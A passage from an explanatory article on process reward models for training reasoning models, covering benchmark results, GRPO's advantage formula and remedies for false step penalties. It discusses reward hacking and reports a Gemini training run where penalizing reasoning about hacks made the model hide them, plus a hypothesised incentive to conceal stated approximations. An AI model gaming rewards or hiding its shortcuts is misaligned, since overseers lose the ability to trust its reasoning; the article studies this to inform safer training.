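| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6 | 26.9 | 24.0 |
| DataPRM | 37.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |

The 7B mathematics PRM's selections got worse as the number of solutions to choose from grew. Each extra solution is another one the PRM might overrate. Training against a PRM carries the same risk on a larger scale, because the model produces many thousands of solutions and learns from the ones that score best.

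The half mark itself made only a small difference. Without it, DataPRM chose correctly on about five fewer of the 450 questions when choosing among 16 solutions per question.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and abandoned them. Its paper on R1 gave three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, intermediate steps are hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, training a model against a PRM leads to reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the PRM. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation. It relied mainly on simple rules that checked answers and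 formatting.

Approximation strengthens the second objection. DeepSeek was worried about the cost and quality of labels, but for some approximate steps even willing experts disagree.

Zhao and colleagues later made progress on a smaller scale by training an 8-billion-parameter model with Sci-PRM's scores and comparing it with the same model trained on an outcome reward.

| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome reward | Sci-PRM |
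|---|---|---|---|
| BioProBench (laboratory procedures) | 61.0 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 60.1 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Mol-Instructions (proteins and other molecules) | 37.5 | 40.2 | 54.6 |

The largest gain was on test questions from Mol-Instructions, which also supplied some of the PRM's training problems. None of the three benchmarks tests physics derivations. Sci-PRM was also trained partly on rollout labels, so it may have accepted some wrong steps that still led to correct answers.

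Qiu and colleagues report a similar advantage for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DataPRM. It scored 78.7% on one data-analysis benchmark and 64.8% on another, higher than the same model trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only version stopped improving after about 200 training steps, as its outputs became less varied.

One reason that step scores can help lies in how the training works. Qiu and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and gives each one an "advantage":

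advantage = (reward − group average)/(group standard deviation).

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every solution in the group has the right answer, an outcome reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Step scores can differ between those solutions, so the model can still learn from them. Zhao and colleagues also credit Sci-PRM with making this loss of training signal less of a problem.

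These results partly answer DeepSeek's objections. A step is easier to define when it consists of a piece of code and its output, and a PRM that can run code has a better way to check it. But the experiments used small models, and they don't show whether a much stronger model would learn to exploit the PRM. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that training on checkable outcomes has substantially improved reasoning in mathematics and code. It also warns that learned scores are only proxies for what developers want, and that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

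### An incentive to keep quiet

Suppose a PRM flags the line "assuming small angles, replace sin θ with θ" 20% of the time, but the bare equation F = mgθ only 5% of the time. Both lines lead to the same answer. A model trained on these scores will gradually learn not to state the small-angle assumption, which a reader needs to check whether the approximation applies.

If four solutions all have the right answer and the PRM deducts a little from one for stating an assumption, GRPO gives only that solution a negative advantage. Because the formula divides by the spread of the group's scores, losing a hundredth of a mark has the same effect as losing half a mark, as long as the other three solutions score the same. In this example, the PRM would make the deduction four times as often when a solution states the approximation as when it leaves it unstated.

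It isn't clear whether real PRMs flag stated approximations more often than unstated ones. They might, because an explicit assumption gives a judge something to object to, and several labelling rules list unwarranted assumptions as errors. But PhysElite takes off half a mark for a missing condition, which rewards stating conditions. In REVEAL, rounded numbers without a word like "about" caused many more disputes than those with one, though we don't know how common each kind was. Developers could test this by deleting "assuming small angles" from a set of sound solutions and checking whether the PRM's scores rise.

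There is better evidence that penalties can teach a model to conceal things. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, wording related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

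If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without the reasoning in view, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Both the run and the model were small, and Google didn't use the run for any production model.

Google's work concerned shortcuts in general, not approximations in physics. Google wanted the model to stop taking shortcuts, whereas a physics teacher wants students to keep approximating and to say when they do. If a penalty discouraged a model from stating its approximations but not from making them, it would only remove the useful statements.

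### The safety case for rewarding steps

Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues thought that rewarding steps could make AI systems safer as well as more accurate. An outcome reward reinforces any reasoning that reaches the right answer, even reasoning that people would reject if they read it. Rewarding steps instead reinforces reasoning that people have checked and approved, which should also keep it understandable. In Uesato and colleagues' best results, 3.4% of correct answers relied on faulty reasoning, down from 14.0% in the best earlier work. Lightman and colleagues found that step supervision also produced better answers, so developers wouldn't have to give up performance for safety.

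This argument assumes that the labels match what competent people would approve of. They mostly do in school mathematics, but labels for approximate derivations may follow a rule that nobody would defend on reflection, such as rejecting every equation that is not exactly true. Training on those labels would move the model away from good scientific practice.

It also assumes that the written steps keep reflecting how the model reached its answer. Google's run shows that a penalty can weaken that link. A developer who saw only the 61% fall in hacking-related wording might have concluded that the model had become more honest.

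None of this makes outcome rewards safe. The student who used T₀ at 40° out of habit would still get full marks, and a hack succeeds by passing a check on the result that it should fail. The evidence is stronger against penalizing what a model admits than against looking at its reasoning.

The safety case seems strongest if developers reward only the steps of the finished solution, not the model's private reasoning. Lightman and colleagues' models wrote their solutions directly, but many current models reason at length first. If the private reasoning mentions an approximation that the solution leaves out, a developer can find the omission by comparing the two. This works only if training on the solution doesn't also change the private reasoning, which it might, because the same model writes both.

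### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to give no reward or penalty for steps that experts dispute. This works well if the false flags are concentrated in a few steps, but much less well if they are spread evenly. In the earlier example, where the PRM flagged one approximation 40% of the time and the other 12 steps 1% each, ignoring the approximation raises the pass rate from 53% to 89%. However, bad approximations also go unpenalized, and a model may learn to make its weakest steps look like matters of opinion.

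Developers could instead train the PRM on soft labels, such as the share of experts who accepted a step. This keeps the experts' disagreement in the data, but its effect depends on how developers combine the step scores. If three out of five experts accept an approximation, its score of 0.6 still lowers the solution's score by 40% under the product rule, but lowers the mean of 13 steps by only about 3%. DataPRM's half mark also gives partial credit, but it is meant for mistakes that the solver should later correct, and a good approximation doesn't need correcting.

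Rewarding declared assumptions would directly counter the incentive to hide them. But a bonus for any declaration would be easy to exploit, since a model could write "assuming small angles" in every solution, even for a pendulum released from 60°. It would be safer to reward only statements that someone can check, such as "The angle stays below 10°, so the error in the force is at most about 0.5%," which a program can confirm from the problem. A more modest rule would be to score each step with and without its stated assumption and keep the higher score. Then admitting an approximation could never lower the model's score, though scoring would take about twice as much computation.

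Combining step scores with the outcome limits the damage from false flags. Qiu and colleagues used

total reward = (1 − β) × outcome + β × mean step score,

with β = 0.5. They also replaced the last step's score with the outcome whenever the two differed. With these choices, every right answer beats every wrong one. A right answer earns at least 0.5 even if the PRM gives zero to all the earlier steps, and a wrong one always earns less than 0.5. The step scores only decide the order among solutions with the same outcome. With β = 0.8, a ten-step solution with a wrong answer could earn up to 0.72, while a right answer with nine wrongly flagged steps would earn 0.28.

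But this protection doesn't remove the incentive to conceal, which still applies among solutions with the right answer. It also gives at least half marks to a solution that reaches the right answer by luck. And it requires an accepted answer, which open-ended research may not have. The reward would then depend entirely on the step scores, and nothing would offset a PRM's mistakes about approximations.
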